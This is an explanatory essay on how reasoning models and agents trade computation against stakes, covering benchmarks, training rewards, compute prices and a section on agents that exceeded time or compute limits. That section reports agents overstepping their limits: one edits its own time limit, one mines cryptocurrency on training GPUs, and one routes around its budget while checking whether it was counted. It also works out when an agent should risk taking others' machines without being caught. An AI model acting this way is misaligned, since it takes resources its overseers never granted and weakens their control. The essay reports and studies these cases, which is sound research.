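These exams test how a model responds to relative stakes, because the token budget is fixed and multiplying every question's points by 100 would not change the best plan. When tokens are short, a model should favour the questions that earn the most points per token. For example, a question worth 15 points that takes 3,000 tokens earns 5 points per thousand tokens, so it should come before a question worth 3 points that takes 1,000.

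### Effort followed the order of the questions

Each model wrote one continuous text for the whole exam, so Fan and colleagues had to work out which question each passage was about. The questions had labels (Q1, Q2 and so on), and the researchers counted the text from each label to the next as work on the labelled question. If a model working on Q3 mentions Q7 in passing and then returns to Q3 without naming it, this method wrongly counts the rest of the passage towards Q7. Fan and colleagues consider the method approximate but reliable for most of the texts.

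They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Tokens spent on a question, correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Its difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Its position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

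For the first row, the researchers randomly assigned each question a value between 1 and 15 points. For the other two, every question was worth 10 points, and the researchers separated the effects of difficulty and position statistically.

The result for five questions is weak evidence against the second premise. The open-weight models seriously attempted 80% of the questions in those exams, and a model with enough tokens for nearly every question has little reason to favour the valuable ones. In the longest exams, they seriously attempted only 40%, so the choice of which questions to attempt mattered much more. Yet points still accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how the models ranked questions by effort, while position accounted for about 23%.

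The models also chose the wrong questions. Fan and colleagues had each model work on every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, to estimate each question's points per token. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions a model attempted overlapped 59% with the best choices, which is no better than chance, and 76% with the first questions on the list. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong when it worked on them separately. An agent that satisfied the first premise would give up on many of these, although it can't always tell early on that it will get a question wrong.

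Point values that follow an obvious pattern may affect some models' choices, even if random ones hardly do. In exams that put the hardest questions first, Qwen3-32B mostly followed the printed order when those questions were worth the most points (a correlation of 0.55), but tended slightly towards the reverse order when they were worth the least (−0.25). Three of the other four open-weight models also moved away from the printed order in that case. The two DeepSeek-V4 models largely kept to it, and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

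Telling the models to plan helped only partly. When the researchers added a sentence saying that questions differ in difficulty and that the model should plan its token use, the open-weight models attempted 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%. But the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models spread their effort more evenly without directing it to the valuable questions.

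### Plans from a wider range of models

The exams were not run on the strongest closed models, which people can use only through their developers. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 20 models on a related task, including closed models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families, some of them smaller versions such as Claude Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini.

Each model first solved a set of about 30 problems one at a time, while the researchers recorded which ones it got right and how many tokens each took. In a separate session, the model saw the same problems and a token budget of half the recorded total. It had to say in advance which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. On the researchers' scale, a random order scores 0 and a plan made with perfect knowledge of the recorded results scores 1.

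The plans scored 0.10 on average when only the total budget counted, and −0.60 when a problem earned a point only if its allocation covered the tokens used in the recorded solution. The second rule is harsh, because a score of zero still means matching random orders under the easier rule, and a model with fewer tokens might have found a shorter solution. But the models' own allocations were still worse than an equal split. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta divided the same budget equally among the problems a model had chosen, they recovered 57% of the gap between the two scores.

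This is a problem for the first premise, because an agent that has little idea how many tokens a computation will use can't weigh those tokens against the computation's value. The study doesn't test the second premise, since every problem was worth one point.

### What determines the length of reasoning

One influence on how long a model reasons is the effort setting that many developers offer. *HireWatch* (2026), which tests whether language models follow American employment law under pressure, compared low and high settings. In prompts that included a policy memo, the high setting roughly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, from 2,058 to 4,295 tokens. It tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning but added only 11% to Qwen3 235B's.

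*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the effort setting had almost no effect on how much two models wrote on arithmetic problems, and that length varied far more between tasks than between settings. The paper suggests that the setting works mainly as an upper limit, while training determines how a model divides its effort among problems.

*Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems was much longer when it began with "Okay" or "Alright". The difference remained when the researchers chose the first word themselves, so differences in question difficulty can't fully explain it.

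This complicates a more natural test of the second premise, in which researchers would give a model the same question with and without a sentence saying that a patient's life depends on the answer. That sentence could lengthen the model's reasoning just by changing how the reasoning opens. Researchers could rule this out by making the reasoning start with the same word in both versions.

Developers can also train a model to reason for longer or shorter. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) survey these methods in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* and describe a common aim of maximizing performance minus a weighted measure of computation. Some methods reward the model for hitting a target length, while others penalize long answers more heavily on easy problems. Wu and colleagues define adaptive reasoning as matching effort to features of the input such as difficulty and uncertainty. A model trained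 this way learns to tell hard problems from easy ones, but it may never have to consider how much each problem matters.

### A reward with a price for each token

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training reward directly on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a passage of reasoning z, the reward is

reward = log P(right answer, given z) − log P(right answer, without z) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

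P is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helped.

Suppose the penalty per token, γ, is 0.01 (an invented value) and the model assigns a probability of 20% to the right answer to an easy question without any reasoning. Reasoning for 60 tokens raises this to 80%, and reasoning for 150 tokens raises it to 95%. The reward is log(0.80/0.20) − 0.60, or 0.79, for the short passage and log(0.95/0.20) − 1.50, or 0.06, for the long one, so training favours the short one. On a hard question, the probability might start at 1% and rise to 5% with 60 tokens or to 60% with 150. The rewards are then 1.01 and 2.59, so training favours the long passage.

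De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small Llama models with this reward. The models used 23% to 32% fewer tokens than with an earlier training method, and were slightly more accurate in most cases. The smaller model used an average of 145 tokens on questions it could not previously answer without reasoning, and 72 on the others. A standard version of that model, trained to follow instructions, used 222 tokens on the first group and 221 on the second.

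These models fit the first premise better, since they learned to stop sooner when reasoning helped less. But the reward doesn't measure that help the way an exam would. Because it uses logarithms, an improvement from 1% to 60% is worth about three times as much as one from 20% to 80%, though the two are worth about the same on an exam.

The reward also has no term for a question's importance, and training gave every question the same weight. If someone multiplied the first two terms by k to represent importance, the long passage would earn the higher reward on the easy question as well once k passed about 5.2.

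### Why larger rewards can disappear in training

Multiplying the whole reward for a question by 100 to make the question more important would have no effect with this method. The model writes four passages for each question, and training keeps the ones whose reward is above the average for that question. Multiplying all four rewards by 100 also multiplies their average by 100, so training keeps the same passages.

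Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way of training reasoning models, removes the scale in a similar way. The model answers a question several times. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. In this invented example, a right answer is worth 1 and each token costs 0.001:

| Answer | Reward | Normalized reward | Normalized reward if a right answer is worth 100 |
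|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| Right, 300 tokens | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.1 | −0.78 | −0.998 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.3 | −1.18 | −1.002 |

If the reward for a right answer and the penalty per token both rise 100-fold, the third column does not change, because only their ratio matters, as with the stakes-to-cost ratio in the models of an ideal agent. If the reward rises to 100 and the penalty per token stays the same, a shorter right answer has almost no advantage over a longer one, and training puts hardly any pressure on the model to be brief.

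The exception is a group in which all the answers are right, because their rewards then differ only by length. If half the answers have 100 tokens and half have 300, the short ones get 1 and the long ones −1, whether a right answer is worth 1 or 100. For questions that a model always gets right, higher stakes would therefore not weaken the pressure for short answers. This is reasonable if the model can't fail, but a group of four or eight answers may not show a small risk of error that would matter in an important case.

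### A controller that decides when to stop

In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to supervise a reasoning model, which they left unchanged. After each paragraph of reasoning, the smaller model either lets the reasoning continue or prompts the reasoning model to use more concise steps, skip to the essential ones, or finish and answer.

The controller's reward is −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than the other right answers to the same question. Across seven benchmarks, the controller shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's output by 53% and raised its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. On one mathematics benchmark, it let the reasoning continue at 77% of its decisions on the hardest problems and 66% on the easiest.

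Deciding when to stop seems to be a separate skill from solving problems. When Wen and colleagues used the much more capable GPT-5.6-Luna as the controller, it cut the reasoning even further, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics exam, fell from 50% to 30%. With the trained controller, accuracy was 57%.

The researchers also trained controllers with different rewards, which allows a direct test of how stakes in training affect the length of reasoning. Their training subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. What matters is the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, relative to the bonus for brevity. The table gives the average number of tokens on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks:

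| Gap divided by bonus | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,284 | 4,626 | 1,463 |
| 3 | 1,553 | 5,013 | 1,998 |
| 4 (standard) | 1,644 | 5,899 | 2,234 |
| 5 | 1,739 | 6,261 | 2,789 |
| 6 | 1,921 | 8,106 | 4,818 |
| No controller | 2,857 | 10,570 | 5,349 |

Reasoning gets longer with each increase in the ratio on all five benchmarks. When the ratio triples, reasoning becomes between 1.5 and 3.3 times as long. The square-root rule would give about 1.7 times, though the comparison is loose because the bonus depends on relative length rather than subtracting a fixed amount per token. Longer reasoning didn't always improve accuracy. Going from the standard ratio to the highest one raised accuracy from 88% to 91% on MATH-500, but lowered it from 57% to 44% on AIME 2024 and from 42% to 38% on GPQA Diamond.

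### How models could come to respond to stakes

The second premise therefore seems to describe the training of these systems better than it describes the trained models. Raising the reward for right answers in training makes reasoning longer, but raising the points a prompt offers for them has little effect, at least in the models Fan and colleagues tested. The first premise holds loosely. Models have learned to stop where stopping raised their reward in training, but they are poor at predicting how much reasoning a problem will take, and they use many tokens on problems they can't solve.

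Neither limitation looks permanent. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to solve some problems and skip others under a shared token budget, although Fan and colleagues point out that it takes the problems in a fixed order. During training, a developer could also state each question's value in the prompt and multiply the reward for a right answer by that value, while keeping the penalty per token the same. The results with different controllers suggest that a model trained this way would learn to reason longer when the stated value was higher. Developers have a commercial reason to try this, because a model that saves its tokens for important questions is cheaper to run.

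People can make the premise true without new training. Someone with an important question can choose the high effort setting, and a company can reserve its largest token budgets for its most valuable problems. Search would then increase with the stakes as people see them, even if the model did not detect that the question was important. The fifth premise, that high stakes for the AI are high stakes for people, would also be unnecessary, because people would decide which questions get the longest search.

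## AI agents that tried to get more time or computing power

People usually decide how much time and computing power an AI agent gets, but an agent that can edit files, run programs or call paid services can sometimes get more. The best amount of search depends on the cost of each step as well as on the stakes, so an agent that can lower its own costs may search further than its designers intended. Developers have reported several cases of agents exceeding their limits on time or computing power. Most look like errors or by-products of training. The best evidence that an agent did this on purpose comes from a run that used about six cents' worth of unauthorized computation.

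### An edited time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a Sakana AI system that used language models such as GPT-4o to carry out small machine-learning projects. The system proposed an idea, edited a ready-made experiment program, ran it and wrote a paper. When an experiment exceeded the time limit, the system "in some cases" tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The paper doesn't give a more exact frequency. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, add that the system raised a two-hour limit to four hours.

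The edit served a narrow purpose, since more time would have let the experiment finish. But the same system once filled nearly a terabyte of storage by saving its progress at every training step, and once kept starting new processes until someone intervened. Neither is likely to have helped its research. An independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), found that coding errors stopped five of twelve ideas from running, and that the system often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. A system that tries one quick repair after another may extend a time limit just because that line is easy to change.

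### Processors that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is a language-model agent that a team backed by the Chinese company Alibaba trained to do software tasks. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts coincided with times when the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the team's graphics processors (GPUs) to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. Security violations recurred across several runs, but the report doesn't say how many involved mining.

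Mining was neither part of any task nor needed for one. The report calls these behaviours "instrumental side effects", which leaves it unclear whether they were a means to anything. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects them to the old warning that AI systems will seek resources whatever their goals. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* treats them as a side effect of reinforcement learning rather than a decision.

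The second reading fits the evidence better. Mining took processors away from training, leaving less computing power for the work the agent was supposed to do. The coins could have paid for more computing power later, but the team reported no sign that the agent tried to spend them.

### A way around a budget

In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six advanced models to act as researchers and improve a smaller language model. In the main experiment, each agent had $500 per run for training, testing and calls to other models, while the researchers paid separately for the agent's thinking. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found that it could call other models through the account that paid for its thinking. It made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06, and checked its balance before and after to see whether they counted against its budget, which they did not. A second AI system monitoring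 the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the run. They describe no similar episode in the 41 runs they kept.

The balance checks are good evidence that the agent was looking for calls that its budget didn't cover. It may have wanted variety instead of extra computation, since the rules also allowed it only one outside model as a source of training examples, and the new route gave it about 14. It probably wasn't short of money, because the six agents spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of their total allowances. The researchers stopped it before it had used the route for any research.

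### Limits that agents exceeded by mistake

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which an agent had to produce a research paper by a deadline. In three of them, after software condensed the agent's record of the conversation, the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. One of these agents noticed the mistake and withdrew the entry it had added. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before finishing a draft, so the extra time was of little use to them.

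Lost information also explains a case in *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train language models. One agent acknowledged a rule against using a paid model to generate training data, then broke it once the rule was no longer in the text available to it. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), an agent allocated one GPU reserved three every time, but left part of its total budget unused. The paper attributes this to poor estimates of how long the work would take.

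Other reports contain too little detail to show what the agents were trying to achieve. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) mentions one violation of a ban on training models on a cluster's login machines. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that a model whose computing resource had disappeared tried to get into other machines "without a good reason to do so".

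### What a faster machine is worth

Even if most of these agents had no such purpose, a well-designed bounded agent could have one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists both money and computation as resources an agent uses to make decisions. The agent should buy computing power as long as the improvement in its decisions is worth more than the price.

In the model where an agent draws candidates until one beats a stopping threshold, the threshold is the score the agent would accept in exchange for not searching at all. The value of searching, after subtracting the cost of the draws, is therefore k times the threshold, where k stands for the stakes and c for the cost of a draw. With exponentially distributed scores, this gives

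value of searching = k × ln(k/c).

A machine that halves c adds k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so its worth to the agent rises in proportion to the stakes. The next halving is worth the same amount again. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula is

value of searching = k − √(2ck).

Halving c then adds only about 0.41 × √(ck), and even free computation would add no more than √(2ck). At a starting cost of 0.01 per draw, the most an agent should pay to halve its costs is:

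| Distribution of scores | k = 1 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.69 | 69 |
| Heavy-tailed | 100 | 1,000,000 |

How strongly an agent is motivated to get more time or computing power therefore depends on the task. An agent looking for a better engine design, with no obvious limit on how good a design can be, may be willing to pay a lot for faster hardware. An agent choosing between two options it already has is more like the uniform case, because the value of halving its costs grows roughly with the square root of the stakes.

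Buying computing power can also make search much more sensitive to the stakes. Suppose a machine m times as fast costs m − 1 points and cuts the cost of a draw to c/m. If scores are exponential and the stakes are k times the original, buying the machine gains the agent k × ln m − (m − 1), which is highest when m equals k. At the original stakes, the agent buys nothing and makes 100 draws on average. At a hundred times the stakes, it buys a machine a hundred times as fast and makes a million draws on average, compared with 10,000 on its old machine. With uniform scores and the same prices, it buys nothing in either case.

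When an experiment has a deadline, the value of extra time depends on whether the experiment would finish without it. Extending a two-hour limit to four hours lets a three-hour experiment produce a result, but doesn't help a one-hour experiment. The AI Scientist's experiment needed more time than its limit allowed, though the system could also have solved this by shortening the experiment.

*Organon* (2026) describes an agent that used more computation with permission. The agent managed a search for record solutions to mathematical problems, including the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. After 35 attempts without a new record on that problem, the agent began giving more computing time to each attempt to extend a solution, and the search started making progress again. Two other stalled searches improved after the agent gave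 its workers better information, so searches don't always stall for lack of computing power.

### Why most goals might favour more resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes the reasoning that an agent with more resources can better achieve its goals, whatever they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom's list of such goals, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats, includes acquiring resources and improving one's own thinking, and buying computing power does both.

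Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled part of this argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). In their model, the universe is divided into regions, and an agent cares what happens in only some of them. If it can extract more resources from another region than the extraction uses up, and those resources are useful elsewhere, its best plan will generally be to take them, even though it doesn't care about that region. By the same reasoning, an agent with no interest in a company's other projects would still have a reason to use their servers.

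*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and others, examines which plans are best for most possible goals. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to three, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent's goal ranks highest. The second door is the right choice 75% of the time, even though the agent was given no preference for keeping its options open. The paper's theorems extend this result to more complicated environments if the agent always finds the best plan. But the paper also shows that the action that preserves the most power can be a detour, which makes it less likely to be the best one.

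Because no bounded agent always finds the best plan, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) weakened the assumption that agents do. It covers many decision procedures that would steer towards different outcomes if someone changed their goal. An agent that stops searching early could still fit this description. For systems that learn their behaviour, Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the prediction of power-seeking applies only to the extent that the system pursues the reward it was trained on.

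*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) compares these results to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. It finds some support for the idea that money, energy and computing power are worth having for almost any goal. But a result about free resources doesn't determine how much an agent should give up to get them, and in the uniform case that amount was almost nothing.

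### Objections to the general claim

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and works out which choices it would tend to make. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and leave more options open later. These biases can conflict. For example, extra servers would give an agent more options, but trying to seize them leaves more to chance because the attempt might fail. In a reply to critics, Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision, and suggests that anyone who disagrees with him should question how he assigns probabilities to desires.

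Developers don't pick agents' goals at random. They mostly train agents for work such as programming and research, where extra computation often helps. But they can also train agents to respect limits, so the resulting goals could favour taking resources less than random goals would.

Another objection is that many tasks are bounded. Once an agent has translated a letter correctly, a faster processor would barely help. Supporters can reply that an agent is rarely certain it has succeeded, and that extra resources can nearly always raise its chances a little, as the refilling copies did for the cauldron robot. But such a small improvement gives the agent a strong reason to seek more resources only when the stakes are enormous or the resources are almost effortless to get.

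Taking resources without permission also carries a risk. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes exceptions to instrumental convergence where other agents' behaviour depends on what they know about the agent's goals, and people who catch an agent taking computing power may shut it down. Suppose the agent could halve its costs by using someone else's machines, but would lose the whole outcome if caught. If searching on its own machine is worth V and the extra computing power adds g, it should take the risk only if the chance of being caught is below g/(V + g). In the three examples, the highest acceptable chance is:

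| Distribution of scores | k = 1 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 13% | 7% |
| Heavy-tailed | 50% | 50% |

In the first two cases, higher stakes should make the agent more careful, because it has more to lose and the extra computing power adds a smaller share of the total. If the penalty is fixed, higher stakes should make the agent less careful. With exponential scores, a 10% chance of a 10-point penalty is an expected loss of 1 point, which is more than the gain of 0.69 at the original stakes but very little compared with a gain of 69 at higher stakes.

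The threat of losing everything also deters an agent only if it expects a good result without breaking the rules. If its experiment is certain to run out of time, the value it expects from following the rules, V, is zero, and extending the limit is worthwhile unless the agent is certain to lose everything.

### Budgets that agents leave unspent

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* divides instrumental convergence into two claims. The first is that certain resources would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Computing power could help with a wide range of goals without agents being likely to pursue it, and recent experiments suggest that this is roughly true of today's agents.

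*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which agents could check their remaining time and money at any time. Both projects ended with more than half of their model-call budget unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. The researchers suspect that models misjudge what they can do in a few hours because they learn from human writing how long work takes.

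Agents also waste computing power they already have. In *ComputeWise* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 performed the same 16 training jobs in two runs, but tied up 14.7 GPU-hours of capacity in one and 6.9 in the other. Of 125 runs the researchers could compare with a reference schedule, 32 took at least twice as long as the schedule. According to the paper, its tasks don't show how often such waste occurs in general.

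Some of this restraint may be sensible. Meng and colleagues doubled the budget from $500 to $1,000 for four combinations of agent and test. Three scores rose, two of them only slightly. In the fourth combination, Opus 5 spent nearly twice as much and its score fell by six percentage points. These were single runs, so chance could explain the differences, but the results give little reason to think the agents were short of money.

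An agent that uses only half of its allotted time or computing power has little to gain from a larger allotment, unless the larger one allows something that the smaller one doesn't. Agents could have more to gain as developers train them to make better use of long projects, because each extra hour would then improve their results more.

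## Sixty-eight open mathematics problems and what larger budgets bought

Some agents leave half their budgets unused, but a hard enough problem can use up an agent's whole budget. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published a test of five models on 68 open mathematical conjectures. Every failed attempt continued until its budget ran out.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to prove or disprove open conjectures in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the questions of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Bloom chose the conjectures from the 652 problems on the site that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be one whose solution by a human would be worth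 a paper in a high-level journal. The agent had one attempt at each conjecture and had to stop after $300 of computation or 72 hours of work, whichever came first.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra alone, using larger budgets and various changes to the agent, and the total rose to five. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

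A long search is unusually safe here because it is very hard to satisfy the objective in a way nobody wanted. The checking program rejects a proof that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial, or one that proves a theorem that only resembles it. An unexpected solution that passes is a discovery, as when one of Astra's results contradicted what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected.

### Why five solutions instead of two is not a controlled comparison

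| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The three extra solutions cannot be credited to the extra money alone, because the budgets, the agent's design and the number of attempts all varied, and a conjecture counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The other four models had no further attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom warn against treating the larger total as a benchmark score.

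The cost of the benchmark run is also uncertain. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, the failed attempts cost between $545 and $572 each instead of the intended $300. With 65 failures, the whole run must have cost about $37,000. The $20,000 figure seems to be $300 multiplied by the 68 problems. If the $220,000 is at Astra's actual prices, total spending was about six times the cost of the benchmark run, not eleven times.

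This accident provides the nearest thing to a fair comparison of spending limits. During the benchmark run, Astra also disproved problem 1, the oldest in the set, after spending $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this out of the score because it exceeded $300. With the same agent and one attempt at each conjecture, a limit of $300 therefore gave two solutions and a limit of about $550 gave three. The test isn't clean, because when the agent had spent $300, its display showed about $160 spent and $140 still available, and it might have worked differently if the display had been correct.

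The successful attempt at problem 548, one of the two remaining solutions, cost $363, less than the failed attempt at the same problem in the benchmark run. The agent therefore didn't succeed by searching longer. Either it had better luck or the changes to its design helped.

Repeated attempts achieved very little on the rest of the set. If each of the 172 failed attempts had had a 2% chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would have been only about 3%. Astra solved two of the problems every time and never solved 56 of them in two to five attempts each. For most of these problems, a few more searches of the same kind seem worth almost nothing.

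Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from one release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Epoch AI doesn't report what those proofs cost, so we can't tell from them how much of the progress came from larger budgets and how much came from a better model.

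### How fast computing gets cheaper

In the simple models, cheaper search steps have the same effect as higher stakes. So if the price of computing falls, a decision should get a longer search even if it is no more important than before.

How fast the price is falling depends on the benchmark. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of reaching a given score on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on a set of hard science questions and about twelvefold a year on a mock mathematics exam. On a software engineering test, they had too little data to be sure that the price had fallen at all.

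Researchers at Epoch had earlier estimated that the price per token, for models of equal performance, was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why that estimate differs from theirs. Newer reasoning models write far more tokens per question, so the price of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. Epoch's data also started earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and covered fewer models.

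Neither figure is quite the cost of one more step of computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the hardware for a given amount of computation gets about 30% cheaper each year. They attribute a further threefold fall each year to better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result, and some of the rest to competition between sellers. The choice of measure makes a large difference to how soon a hundredfold fall would arrive:

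| Measure | Fall per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token, at equal performance | 10 to 1,000 times | 8 months to 2 years |
| Price of a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times | 2 to 3 years |
| Hardware for the same computation | 1.4 times | 13 years |

For someone who wants answers, the price of a given score is probably the best guide. If the price of the $1,384 disproof of problem 1 fell at the same rate, it would be less than $300 within a year. It is far from certain that a trend in exam questions carries over to research mathematics. Some reason for optimism is that the price of the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

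Falling prices haven't led to lower spending at the frontier. The cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3 and 18 times a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. The simple models make different predictions about what an agent should do when the cost of a step falls tenfold:

| Task | Steps of search | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two options that may be nearly equal | 3 times as many | A third as much |
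| Drawing candidates with exponential scores | 10 times as many | The same |
| Drawing candidates with heavy-tailed scores | 100 times as many | 10 times as much |

The rise in spending looks most like the heavy-tailed case. But the benchmark costs are for whichever model scores highest, and most buyers may choose a cheaper one. People may also value the answers more than before, which would raise the stakes as well.

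### Training that replaces search

A developer can also use computing power before the agent faces any decision. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied this by having AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself, learn Hex. In Hex, two players place tokens on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Before each move, the program could search a tree of 1 to 512 positions.

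On a board nine cells wide, a program given ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, a program that searches only one position would need about 200 times as much training to match one that searches 512.

Limiting how much an agent can search when it makes a decision therefore restricts it less than it appears to. A heavily trained agent can quickly produce a move that a less trained one would need a long search to find, much as a hospital program can fall back on a recommendation prepared in advance. Training presumably replaces search best when the decisions resemble those in training. Jones's program trained on exactly the game it later played, but an agent in a new kind of situation would still have to search.

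### Why a thousandfold increase may add only a few steps

Many searches get harder exponentially. If an agent has 10 options at each step, there are 100 sequences of two steps, 1,000 of three, and a million of six. More generally, with b options at each step, multiplying the agent's computation by N lets it look only

log N / log b

steps further ahead. For a thousandfold increase, the formula gives:

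| Options at each step | Extra steps from 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.5 |

If the price of a result keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, it will fall a thousandfold in three to four years. With 10 options at each step, the agent could search at most one step further each year for the same money.

Jones found a similar pattern in Hex, where the training needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board became one cell wider. If this trend continued beyond the boards he tested, a thousand times as much training would take the program from a board nine cells wide to one 12 cells wide.

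This is a strong reason to doubt that limits on search will soon disappear. But a small gain in depth can still matter a great deal. In Hex, ten times as much training added about 500 rating points, enough to win roughly 95% of games against the weaker version. With twice as much training, a program won about two-thirds of its games. Jones notes that the win rate would also be two-thirds if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. He says the match may be a coincidence, but the random-number game works the same way as drawing candidates and keeping the best.

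The argument also applies only to long plans, but a strange solution may be short. For example, the cauldron robot can flood the building by continuing to pour. An agent that draws whole candidates at random doesn't have to look further ahead to find such a plan. If it draws a thousand times as many candidates, it will find ones a thousand times rarer, however few steps they involve.

### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

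More computation improves decisions only if the agent can use it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found questions on which reasoning models did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one set, the model is told it has an apple and an orange, reads up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when the researchers asked for long reasoning.

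DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped more on the questions with five distractions, from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not set the length of these answers, and R1 may have written more when it was already going wrong. When they did set a reasoning budget, its accuracy showed no such drop. Some models did better with more reasoning. For example, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate as its budget grew when the distractions were pieces of code.

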